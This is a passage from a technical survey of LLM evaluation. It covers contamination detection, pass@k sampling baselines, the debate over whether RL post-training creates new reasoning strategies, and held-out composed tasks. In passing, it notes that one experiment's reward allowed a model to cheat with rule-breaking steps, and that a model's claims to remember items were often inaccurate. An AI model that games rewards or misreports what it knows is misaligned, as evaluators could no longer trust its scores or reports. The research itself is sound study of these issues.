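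DeepSeek-R1's results also suggest a fault in the scoring. The model matched at least half of the hidden option for 76.6% of questions, yet it never reproduced an option or a word exactly. The other five models restored 50% to 62% of the words. Reddy M and Karmakar think R1 stored the concepts without the wording, but a long response that discusses the question could produce the same pattern.

### Preventing step-by-step working

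Paraphrasing a problem usually doesn't change its answer. Lan and colleagues use this in Zero-CoT truncation, which stops a model from writing out its working (its "chain of thought", or CoT) before it answers. They begin the model's response with the words that introduce a final answer or, for models that run on a developer's servers, instruct the model to give only the answer. A model that has memorised the link between question and answer can still reply correctly.

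Some models can also solve problems without written working. To allow for this, Lan and colleagues test each model on both the original problems and private copies with new numbers and wording, then compare the scores. Without working, Qwen2.5-Math correctly answered 49.3% of MATH problems from its training data and 31.3% of the altered copies. Paraphrasing the originals lowered the score only to 43.1%. On GSM1K, a set of school problems published after the model was trained, it scored 23.3% on the originals and 22.2% on the copies.

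Letting the model write out its working hides the difference between originals and copies. When it could reason at length about GSM8K, an older set of school problems from its training data, it scored about 96% on both. The comparison assumes that the copies are as hard as the originals. Human raters judged 94 of 100 MATH pairs equally difficult, but a person's sense of difficulty may be a poor guide to what a model can do without written working.

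Lan and colleagues convert the p-value of the comparison into a "Contamination Confidence" between 0.5 and 1. For p below about 0.37, they calculate

B = 1/(−e p ln p), and confidence = B/(B + 1).

Confidence is an upper limit on the probability of contamination, starting from even odds. A p-value of 0.05 gives B ≈ 2.46 and a confidence of 0.71, so the probability is at most 71%. Confidence was between 0.88 and 1 for the sets that Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math had trained on, and at most 0.56 for GSM1K. GPT-4o reached 0.98 on MATH-500 and GPT-5.1 about 0.55, but Lan and colleagues had no independent evidence of what either model had trained on.

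Evaluators need fewer questions to detect contamination when they have access to the model's token probabilities. For a Qwen model that Lan and colleagues had contaminated on purpose, detection took 50 to 100 questions using token probabilities and 200 to 500 using accuracy alone.

### Adding examples instead of removing information

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) describe Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC) in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. They measure the average log-probability that a model assigns to the tokens of an item, then put another item from the same dataset before the first and measure again. The contamination score is the percentage of items whose log-probability falls. If it falls for 850 of 1,000 items, the score is 85%.

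Showing a model an example from an unfamiliar dataset usually makes the next item easier to predict, because the example shows the style and format of the items. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds little and can disrupt the memorised sequence.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on models with public training data, comparing datasets the models had trained on with datasets published later. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, was 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for a simpler method based on the model's prediction error. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, so Zawalski and colleagues treat a score as a warning on its own only if it is above 80%.

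CoDeC measures familiarity with a whole kind of text. After fine-tuning on MMLU, a model also had high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it had not seen, and Zawalski and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't prove the dataset was in the training data. CoDeC is therefore useful for detecting practice on similar problems, which a search for memorised answers would miss. But it can't show which individual items a model recalls, so an evaluator can't use it to split the main test into recalled and unrecalled items.

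### Correct guesses without memory

A model can pass a recall probe without having memorised the solution if the information left in the prompt determines it. Suppose the inputs are Planck's constant in joule-seconds and a frequency in cycles per second, and the target is an energy in joules. Multiplying the inputs gives the right unit, so a model that had never seen the formula E = hf could still write it.

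Huang and colleagues checked their probe on AI Feynman, a set of textbook physics formulas. Ten OpenAI models recalled an average of 58.8% of these, compared with 28.3% of the formulas in SciLaws-Bench. The probe responds to the difference between textbook and research formulas, but some of the gap may come from guessing, since textbook formulas are often simpler as well as more famous.

A more direct control is to give the same probe to a model whose training ended before anyone published the solution. Any correct answer from that model must be a guess or a derivation. Let g be the share of items the earlier model gets right and h the share for the model under test. If both guess equally well, rearranging the earlier formula for retrieved answers gives the memorised share m:

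m = (h − g)/(1 − g).

With h = 40% and g = 10%, the memorised share is about 33%.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of control to CoDeC. The earlier model was Pythia-1.4B, whose training corpus predates both MATH and GSM8K. Its CoDeC scores were 14.9% on MATH and 1.3% on GSM8K, compared with 45.9% and 28.2% for Qwen3-4B. Both Qwen scores are well below the 80% warning level, so an evaluator without the control would probably not have flagged them.

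Lan and colleagues, however, found no sign that a Qwen3 model had memorised the answers in the GSM8K test set. The two findings are compatible, since CoDeC also detects training on similar problems. Some of the gap between Qwen3 and Pythia may also come from Pythia being a smaller and much weaker model.

Any comparison with an earlier model has the same weakness. Newer models are usually better guessers, so g will be too low and the estimate of m too high. Evaluators can avoid this by testing the same model on different items. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) recommends this for studies of memorised books, with the same procedure run on books published after the model's training.

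*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on Wikipedia passages. The researchers gave the model the start of each passage and checked whether it produced exactly the next 10 tokens. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of comparable passages from outside it, so about 24% of the apparent recall was predictable text.

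They also use such controls to test a single suspect item. If k of N control items score at least as high as the suspect item, the p-value is p = (1 + k)/(N + 1). For example, if 2 of 99 formulas published after training score at least as high as the suspect formula, p is 0.03. The test is valid only if the controls resemble the suspect item in source, format, length and anything else that affects how easy it is to guess.

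How much a model can guess also depends on how strictly the evaluator compares answers. *Priced Guidance* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 describe the problem, method and findings of AI papers from their titles, and another model scored from 0 to 100 how well the descriptions matched the papers in meaning. The mean score fell from 87.9 for papers from November 2025 to 52.6 for papers from December. If this drop marks the end of Opus's training data, a title alone was enough to score about 50.

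Exact text is much harder to guess. In *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), models tried to recite the background sections of papers that almost none of the models could have seen, and the mean word overlap was only 0.014. On the reference lists, the oldest model, Mistral-7B, reached up to 0.17 by making up entries.

### Memory that a probe misses

Cooper and colleagues stress that failure to extract a text is not evidence that it was absent from training. For 50-token passages from books, they found that even a probability of 10⁻²¹ under Llama 3.1 70B could be too high to explain by the predictability of the text. A model can therefore retain a measurable trace of a passage that it would almost never produce through sampling.

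The rule for classifying items also misses some memorised formulas. Suppose a model writes the right formula in 20% of its attempts. It has only about a 6% chance of doing so in at least three of five independent attempts. With fourteen such models, there is a 43% chance that none reaches three, and the formula would then count as one that no model recalls. An agent with 30 turns to try different formulas could still come across it.

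In the discovery tests of Huang and colleagues, the agents also received a description of the scientific problem, which the probe had left out and which could help a model recall the formula. The models recovered at least the published form in 61% of simulator problems whose formula no model had recalled in the probe. Some of this was probably inference from the data, and some may have been recall that the probe failed to trigger. When Huang and colleagues also accepted any other published formula that fitted the data well, the recall rate rose by only 0.54 percentage points, so the probe had missed little recall of this kind.

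Different probes can disagree about the same benchmark. In the test by Lan and colleagues, a Qwen2.5-Math model answered 34.0% of MATH-500 correctly without writing out any working, and 32.4% of the altered copies. This gave a confidence of just 0.52 that the benchmark was contaminated. Yet Wu and colleagues had found that a model of the same family could complete more than half of those problems word for word. The version of Lan and colleagues' test that uses token probabilities did detect the contamination, with a confidence above 0.998.

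CoDeC can also miss text that a model has seen. Senatorov and colleagues kept the wording of each GSM8K problem but gave the arithmetic operators new meanings in the prompt. The CoDeC score was 0% for all five models they tested, including one that had scored 78.1% on the original. The prompts still contained the familiar problems, so the 0% scores can't be evidence that the models had never seen them. The added definitions probably made each example informative enough to raise the probability of the next one.

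Asking a model whether it remembers an item doesn't establish whether it does. *PaperScorer* (2026) asked GPT-5.5 whether it remembered the acceptance decisions on scientific papers. The model claimed to remember papers from before its training cutoff much more often than later ones, but the decisions it gave were right only about half to three quarters of the time. It was also no better at judging the papers it claimed to recognise than the others.

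A model may also have memorised a method without the answer. The odd-numbers probe leaves out the limit, so a model that knows only the rule of squares can't reach 250,000, and the evaluator would class the item as not recalled. Zero-CoT truncation also misses this kind of memory by design. If a model has practised on so many variations that it can solve the altered copies too, the gap between the originals and the copies disappears, and Lan and colleagues count the result as genuine ability. That is reasonable for detecting inflated scores, but it doesn't show whether the model devised its method or learned it in training.

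An evaluator could instead ask for the method directly, such as how to add up the first n odd numbers. A model that replies correctly could still have either remembered the method or derived it. The earlier-cutoff control can help separate the two for a recent method, but not for the rule of squares, which is older than any language model.

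## Measuring by repeated sampling what the model could already do

A recall probe can suggest that a model memorised a solution, but the model may also work out solutions it never memorised. Evaluators therefore run a cold-start baseline, sampling the starting model repeatedly, before they credit later training with a new strategy. To make the comparison fair, they give the starting model and the trained model the same prompt, length limit, sampling settings and number of attempts.

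### Estimating pass@k

The crude way to estimate pass@k is to draw k attempts and see whether any is correct, but the result then depends heavily on luck. Evaluators instead draw a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are correct. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten, and 56 of them include neither correct attempt, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. If fewer than k attempts failed, every choice includes a correct attempt and the estimate is 100%. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all problems.

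The formula above is unbiased. Calculating 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ from the observed success rate of 20% gives 49% instead, and this method's estimates are too low on average. But the formula reduces noise only when n is well above k. If a model succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, its estimated pass@512 is 50% and its estimated pass@1,024 is 100%, so a single lucky attempt determines the estimates at the right-hand end of the curve.

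### What zero successes mean

If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n fail, the 95% upper bound on p is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of missing a strategy with a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
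| 16 | 17% | 98% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 88% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 36% |
| 8,192 | 0.04% | 0.03% |

Suppose a starting model solves each of 1,000 problems in 0.1% of its attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, an evaluator will see no success on about 880 of them. If RL then raises the success rate to 10%, the trained model will seem to have learned to solve about 880 new problems. An evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a strategy with a 0.1% rate at least once.

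Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, point out that a language model gives every possible token some probability, so every finite solution has some chance of appearing. An evaluator who says the starting model couldn't produce a solution can therefore only mean that it didn't produce it within a certain number of attempts. The exception is sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens. For example, when a common setting called top-p is 0.95, the sampler keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. A strategy that starts with a discarded token will never appear, no matter how many attempts the evaluator draws.

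The bound also assumes that the prompt does not suppress the model's performance. The chat template that made Qwen2.5's starting performance look poor would still have done so with a million attempts.

### Correct answers by guessing

Drawing more attempts makes the opposite error more likely. A model that guesses at random among five options will pick the right one at least once in 16 attempts with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%, so such a test barely measures ability at k = 16. Even on AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time.

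Programming problems are less vulnerable to lucky guesses, because a program has to pass a set of tests and random code almost never does. Recalled answers are a problem in every field, because a starting model that has memorised an answer in many forms will produce it if sampled enough times.

### The argument that RL reweights existing strategies

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, mostly with 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem.

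They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and followed it through training. The table gives results on 821 held-out competition problems, in per cent.

| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Both trends can arise together without RL adding or removing a strategy. Suppose strategy A solves 80% of the problems in a test and strategy B solves the other 20%. The starting model picks A in 70% of its attempts, so its pass@1 is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, and with 100 attempts it solves nearly every problem. RL rewards A more often, until the model picks it 99.9% of the time. Its pass@1 rises to 80%, but it now has only about a 10% chance of trying B in 100 attempts, so its pass@100 falls to 82%.

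Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL does roughly this, and that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the starting models. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved all but one of those.

They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the starting model, so the starting model could plausibly have written them. This evidence is weak because it comes from only two AIME problems. Perplexity is also an average over all tokens, so a solution could have low perplexity and still contain one very unlikely step, perhaps the one that matters.

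Yue and colleagues' comparison with distillation is more informative. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions stayed well above its own starting model at every k, so the test can detect an expansion in what a model can solve. RL didn't produce one in these experiments. Yue and colleagues suggest this is because the number of possible texts is enormous. An RL program for Go can start from random moves and still find winning ones, but a language model that strays far from its pretrained habits mostly produces nonsense and gets no reward. They limit their conclusion to current methods and think longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might change it.

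### ProRL and the problems that only a trained model solves

*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, is the best-known reply. They argued that earlier experiments had trained models on a single field, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the models could explore. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, summarise the paper as finding that prolonged RL increased coverage (the share of problems a model solves at least once), mainly on synthetic reasoning tasks that the starting model handled badly.

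Wu, Xuan and colleagues retested the ProRL models with much larger samples, up to 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. Four of the eight authors had also worked on ProRL, so the retest was not independent. They compared the models problem by problem, because an average can hide losses on some problems behind gains on others. The counts for the second version of the ProRL model were as follows.

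| Problems solved at least once by | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| The trained model only | 9 | 39 |
| The starting model only | 62 | 113 |
| Neither | 127 | 666 |

In total, RL added 48 problems to the set solved and removed 175. On some puzzles, including BoxNet, the first version of the trained model still led at the largest number of attempts tested. On others, it led only with fewer attempts. In a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model succeeded in 96% of single attempts and the starting model in 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. In a leg-counting task, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

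The 175 losses and 48 gains are hard to compare directly because the starting model had already solved most of the mathematics problems, which left few for RL to gain and many to lose. In mathematics, RL gained 9 of the 136 problems that the starting model had missed (6.6%) and lost 62 of the 1,411 that it had solved (4.4%). On the other tasks, the loss rate was higher than the gain rate, at 9.8% against 5.5%.

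Chance also moves problems between the categories. If a model's success rate on a problem is 1/n, n attempts will include a success 63% of the time. If the same model is run twice with no training in between, there is a 23% chance that the problem looks lost and the same chance that it looks gained. Chance may explain some of the 48 gains and some of the losses. But it is equally likely to produce either, so it can't easily explain why there were over three times as many losses as gains.

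Both sides therefore have real evidence. After ProRL training, the model solved a few problems that the starting model had failed to solve in thousands of attempts, but it could no longer solve a larger number that had been solvable before. Solving a new problem also doesn't show whether the trained model used a new strategy or one that the starting model already had but very rarely used.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

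Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object to pass@k because a starting model may reach many of its correct answers through faulty reasoning. With enough attempts, these lucky answers raise its score to match the RL-trained model's. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RL stayed ahead of its starting model at every K up to 1,024.

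Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions by hand. They selected problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts and looked for at least one correct solution with sound reasoning. On GSM8K, the starting model produced such a solution for 24 of 25 of these problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that a model could occasionally answer without any working, which left 18 of 30. Among the hard problems that remained, the starting model produced a soundly reasoned solution for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model did so for 4 of 6.

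These checks cover few problems, but Wen and colleagues could check many solutions because they used another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge. They confirmed its reliability through manual checks, but even a low error rate matters over so many attempts. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of flawed solutions has a 63% chance of accepting at least one out of 100 flawed solutions. This error would mostly help the base model, so it doesn't explain the trained model's lead. Wrongly rejecting sound solutions might explain it. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, and a judge may reject brief but sound solutions from a base model that hasn't been trained to set out its work.

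One solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct shows how hard it can be to judge whether a solution counts. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. After two failed tries, the starting model applied a valid counting formula but added the ownership figures to 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then added 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancelled, giving the correct answer, 73. A strict judge of reasoning should reject this attempt, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the model already had the strategy could reasonably accept it, because only the arithmetic was wrong.

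Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that rewarding answers alone encourages sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and q the share of attempts with sound reasoning. With large groups of attempts, the average advantage is

(1 − q)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning and −q(α − β)/σ for unsound reasoning,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and q = 0.2, these are about +0.97 and −0.24. As long as sound reasoning gives correct answers more often, RL will tend to make it more common.

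This is a good reason to expect RL to improve reasoning, but it doesn't show whether RL adds strategies. If q is zero, RL has no attempt with sound reasoning to reward. If q starts at 1% and rises to 60%, RL has reweighted something the model could already do. Likewise, the lead in CoT-Pass@K shows that sound solutions became more common, but not where their methods came from.

### A grammar with known training data

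All of these studies use models whose pretraining data is too large or too poorly documented for researchers to tell which strategies it contains. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by generating all the training data for a small model.

Abdulsalam and colleagues used strings over a 20-letter alphabet, with rules that expand a letter into a longer string. With the rules a → bc, b → dff and c → ae, for example, the model can expand a into bc or contract bc into a. No two letters expand into the same string, so a contraction is never ambiguous. The researchers pretrained a 12-layer Transformer, the usual architecture for language models, on random chains of these moves, with exactly one rule applied at each step.

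For RL, they expanded a letter several times and required the model to contract the result back to that letter. The reward was 1 if the steps had the right format, each step began with the string the previous one produced, and the last one ended in the correct letter. The reward did not depend on whether the steps obeyed the rules, so the model could have learned to cheat.

The model had 256 tokens for its answer. At difficulty 1, a solution that applied one rule at a time fitted within this limit. At difficulty 2 it was one step too long, and each further level added a step, making it four steps too long at difficulty 5. The model trained only on difficulties 1 to 3. The starting model achieved the following results, in per cent, on 16 held-out problems at each level.

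| Attempts | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50.0 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |

At difficulties 4 and 5, the starting model failed all 32,768 attempts across 32 problems, so its average success rate on them was below about 0.01%. After RL, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, and Abdulsalam and colleagues describe its success there as reliable. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own successful attempts, worked faster than RL at first but then levelled off, and RL's advantage was largest on the hardest problems.

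Because they knew every rule, they could sort each step the model wrote into one of four types.

| Type of step | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Applies one rule | dff → b |
| Macro | Does several dependent contractions at once | bae → a, which combines ae → c and bc → a |
| Parallel | Does independent contractions at once | dffae → bc |
| Spurious | Any other step, which the rules don't justify | dff → a |

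Early in RL, successful solutions consisted mostly of primitive steps. Macros began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered primitive steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel steps came later. By the end, most of the macros had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so the model was mostly reusing shortcuts it had built up during training.

In the audit, rejection fine-tuning also produced plenty of shortcuts, but many were spurious, while RL kept spurious steps rare, which explains why imitation fell behind. Imitation copies everything in a successful attempt, including its mistakes. RL compares successes with failures on the same problem and reinforces a type of step only if it is more common among the successes. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and a spurious step occurs in one success and both failures. RL discourages the step because it appears in 50%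 of successes and 100% of failures, but imitation would still learn it from the one success.

Pretraining determined whether RL reliably produced macros. When Abdulsalam and colleagues made contractions less likely in the pretraining chains, it never did. They then raised the total number of contractions without making them follow one another as often, which hardly helped. The model needed to have seen contractions in sequence before RL could compress them into one step.

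This is the clearest evidence so far that RL can produce steps absent from the training data, where no macro or parallel step appeared as a single move. It doesn't establish that RL solves problems the starting model can't, because the hard problems were difficult due to the token limit. With more tokens, the starting model might have solved some of them one rule at a time. The 1,024-attempt test also measured only complete solutions, and the starting model may have produced single macros much more often than solutions that needed several. A few of its attempts at difficulties 2 and 3 succeeded, so it must occasionally have found a way to save space, whether or not its steps were valid. The macros are also recombinations of rules the model already knew.

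### The same test with Qwen3-4B

A macro in the grammar is always the same string, so the model might have memorised the strings that earned rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify Boolean circuits (networks of logic gates). For example, A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) simplifies to A, because ⊕ ("exclusive or") is true only when its two inputs differ, so B ⊕ B is always false.

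Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included such simplifications. To reduce this advantage, the researchers replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens and changed the variable names in every problem. They used supervised training to teach the model what the tokens meant and how to remove one gate at a time, and took the resulting model as the baseline.

The model now had 128 tokens, enough for a gate-by-gate solution only at the lowest of five levels. Before RL, it solved 39 of 40 circuits at that level but rarely solved any at the others, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four harder levels. An exact check of every step showed that none of these successes relied on an invalid step and that each used at least one macro.

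| Macro (X and Y can be any expression) | Needed during RL | Correct after RL |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 circuits |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The supervised stage had demonstrated none of the four. The model still applied the first two after the variable names changed, so it had learned the operations rather than memorised strings. It also extended them to the third, which, like the first two, removes a part of the circuit that is always true or always false. It never found the fourth, which works in a different way.

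The replication provides less evidence about pretraining data than the grammar does. Hiding the gates' names didn't remove what Qwen3-4B had already learned about logic, so once it had inferred what a token meant, it could have used textbook identities. The four macros were new compared with what the starting model had produced in 1,024 attempts, but all are elementary results that people had already documented.

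### Coverage gained and lost

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the two sides of the dispute observed different parts of the same process. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model and a Gemma 3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1,024 fell, especially in mathematics, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, which the Qwen model could rarely solve before training, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. The results also depended on the training data. RL on mathematics alone and RL on mathematics plus code moved Qwen's coverage of a set of programming contest problems in opposite directions.

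To examine methods directly, they also drew 16 responses to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model before RL and another 16 after, and used a language model to extract the strategy from each response. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy found in none of the starting model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 responses from before RL compared every pair of positions, while 11 of those from after used binary search, a much faster standard technique.

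Sixteen responses are too few to support a claim of novelty. A strategy that the starting model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of them, so a second batch of 16 from the same untrained model would also contain some strategies missing from the first. Binary search was not new to this model, which had used it on another question before RL. Cheng and colleagues attribute their results to a change in how often the model picks each of its existing strategies. If that is right, coverage can still rise or fall. For example, if RL raises the success rate on a problem from 0.02% to 1%, pass@1,024 rises from about 19% to nearly 100% without any new strategy.

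Zhou (2026) found in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that the losses are concentrated on problems that the starting model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. These successes are rare, but 256 attempts can still find them. At a 1% success rate, a training group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time, and the model then gets no direct signal from that problem. Updates from easier problems still change the model and can make the rare solution even rarer. Zhou tested this explanation by exempting problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts, and keeping the model close to its original behaviour on them. Over three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and coverage compared with ordinary RL, which suggests that at least part of the loss is avoidable.

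Nguyen and colleagues add that training on hard problems can expand coverage, but that forgetting other problems can mask the gain. They pretrained an image classifier on handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then applied RL. Training on the common digits reduced coverage. Training on the rare ones increased it at first, but coverage fell again as the model forgot the common ones. Similarly, in language models, hard problems extended coverage the most, but prolonged training on them damaged performance on easy ones. This would explain why ProRL's gains came mostly on unfamiliar puzzles, where the model had little to forget, and why losses dominate in mathematics.

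*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) takes the argument furthest. It offers a proof that every gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem, provided that each strategy is the only way to solve at least one problem. The proof treats RL as moving probability between strategies. Since the probabilities add up to 100%, one strategy can gain only if another loses, and this lowers the success rate on any problem that only the losing strategy can solve. The result can fail if some strategies aren't the only way to solve any problem. Liu gives a counterexample with two specialised strategies and a third that is nearly as good on their problems and much better on another. Moving probability to the third raises the average success rate without lowering it on any problem.

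Liu concludes that RL "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but Liu's model assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't show whether RL adds to the list. Fitting the grammar experiment into Liu's model would mean counting every macro as a strategy the AI model already had, even macros it had never produced.

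## How to build a held-out composed task

Abdulsalam and colleagues could recognise new steps in their grammar because they knew which moves had already been joined in the model's training data. Evaluators can get similar control in other settings with a held-out composed task. They check that a model has two or more skills, keep certain combinations of those skills out of its training, and test it on those combinations.

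### The procedure

Two functions that change strings of letters can form a composed task. The function f deletes any character that repeats the one before it, so "aab" becomes "ab". The function g puts marks around every character, so "ab" becomes "«a»«b»". The composed task g(f(x)) turns "aab" into "«a»«b»". The order matters, because f(g(x)) gives "«a»«a»«b»". In that case f deletes nothing, because no two neighbouring characters are the same once g has added the marks. Both functions come from a set of 25 that *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses to study RL.

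1. Define the atomic skills, here f and g. Each needs an exact rule so that a program can check the answers.
2. Confirm that the model has each skill by testing f and g separately on new strings. If the model can't apply g, its failure on g(f(x)) is no evidence about combining. Yuan and colleagues first taught their model all 25 functions one at a time.
3. Choose the combinations to withhold. Yuan and colleagues split their functions into two groups, trained on combinations from one group and tested on combinations from the other.
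4. Remove every training item that contains a withheld combination. If g(f(x)) is withheld, longer items such as h(g(f(x))) have to go too.
5. Measure the starting model on the withheld combinations, with many attempts per problem.
6. Train or prompt the model. Training on single skills tests whether it can combine them without practice in combining. Training on other combinations tests whether such practice carries over to new ones.
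7. Test the model on the withheld combinations with the same settings as before, and measure the single skills again.

Removing every relevant item is difficult because one combination can take many forms. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by combining given numbers with the four arithmetic operations. They withheld the pattern A/B + C and the four-number patterns built on it, such as A/B + C + D. They also had to treat equivalent expressions as one pattern, since a sum of four numbers, for example, can be written in 120 ways.

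The baseline should count correct solutions, because a model may be able to produce a pattern but fail to apply it to the right problems. Park and colleagues' starting model could write all the withheld Countdown patterns, but it very rarely used them on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget.

If evaluators prompt the model instead of training it, a worked example of the withheld combination in the prompt counts as exposure. The prompt also has to make the task clear. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that models need to recognise that a task is composed and match each skill to the right step. A model that misreads the examples may fail even if it can carry out both steps.

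Besides accuracy, evaluators can measure how many training examples a model needs. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024) compares the number needed for the composed task with the number needed for the sub-tasks. If the model learns the composed task from fewer examples than the hardest sub-task required, it is probably reusing what it knows. If it needs more examples than all the sub-tasks combined, it may be learning the composed task from scratch.

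### What the single skills predict

Suppose the model applies f correctly 90% of the time and g 80% of the time. If its errors on the two steps are independent, and combining the steps adds no errors, it should get both right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of strings.

Errors often aren't independent, since an awkward string may be hard for both functions. If the model never fails both steps on the same string, its failures add up to 30%, which leaves 70% correct. If every failure on f coincides with a failure on g, 80% are correct. So as long as the single-skill rates hold inside the composed task, the model will get both steps right 70% to 80% of the time, however its errors are related.

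The lower limit follows from a more general result in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, where Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers assembled from the models' own answers to simpler sub-problems. They proved that an assembled answer's error rate is at most the sum of the error rates on its parts, plus any error from the assembly method. This holds even if errors on the parts aren't independent.

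A score of 30% is far too low for correlated errors to explain. The model may be leaving out a function or applying the two in the wrong order. It may also make more errors applying g to the strings that f produces than to those in the single-skill test. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, call this last problem "coverage shift", where composed tasks lead the model to intermediate results that training on single skills may not have covered. In f(g(x)), for example, f receives a string three times as long as the original. In practice, one of Yuan and colleagues' models scored about 90% on single functions but under 25% on pairs, far below the 81% expected if errors were independent.

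Evaluators should measure the single skills again after training, because the predicted score depends on them. A score of 72% is the expected result for a model that carries out f and then g if its accuracy on g is still 80%. If training has raised that accuracy to 95%, the prediction rises to about 86%, and 72% is a shortfall.

A score of 85% is above the upper limit, so the model can't have reached it by running both steps at the measured rates. One harmless explanation is that f shortens the string, which makes g easier. Otherwise, the model may have improved at the single skills during training, seen the combination before, or found a shortcut that skips a step. Sometimes the second step also repairs a mistake in the first.

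Scores also vary by chance. With 100 test strings and a true rate of 72%, about 95% of scores will fall between 63% and 81%. A score of 30% or 85% would therefore be unusual, but 100 strings are too few to distinguish 70% from 80%.

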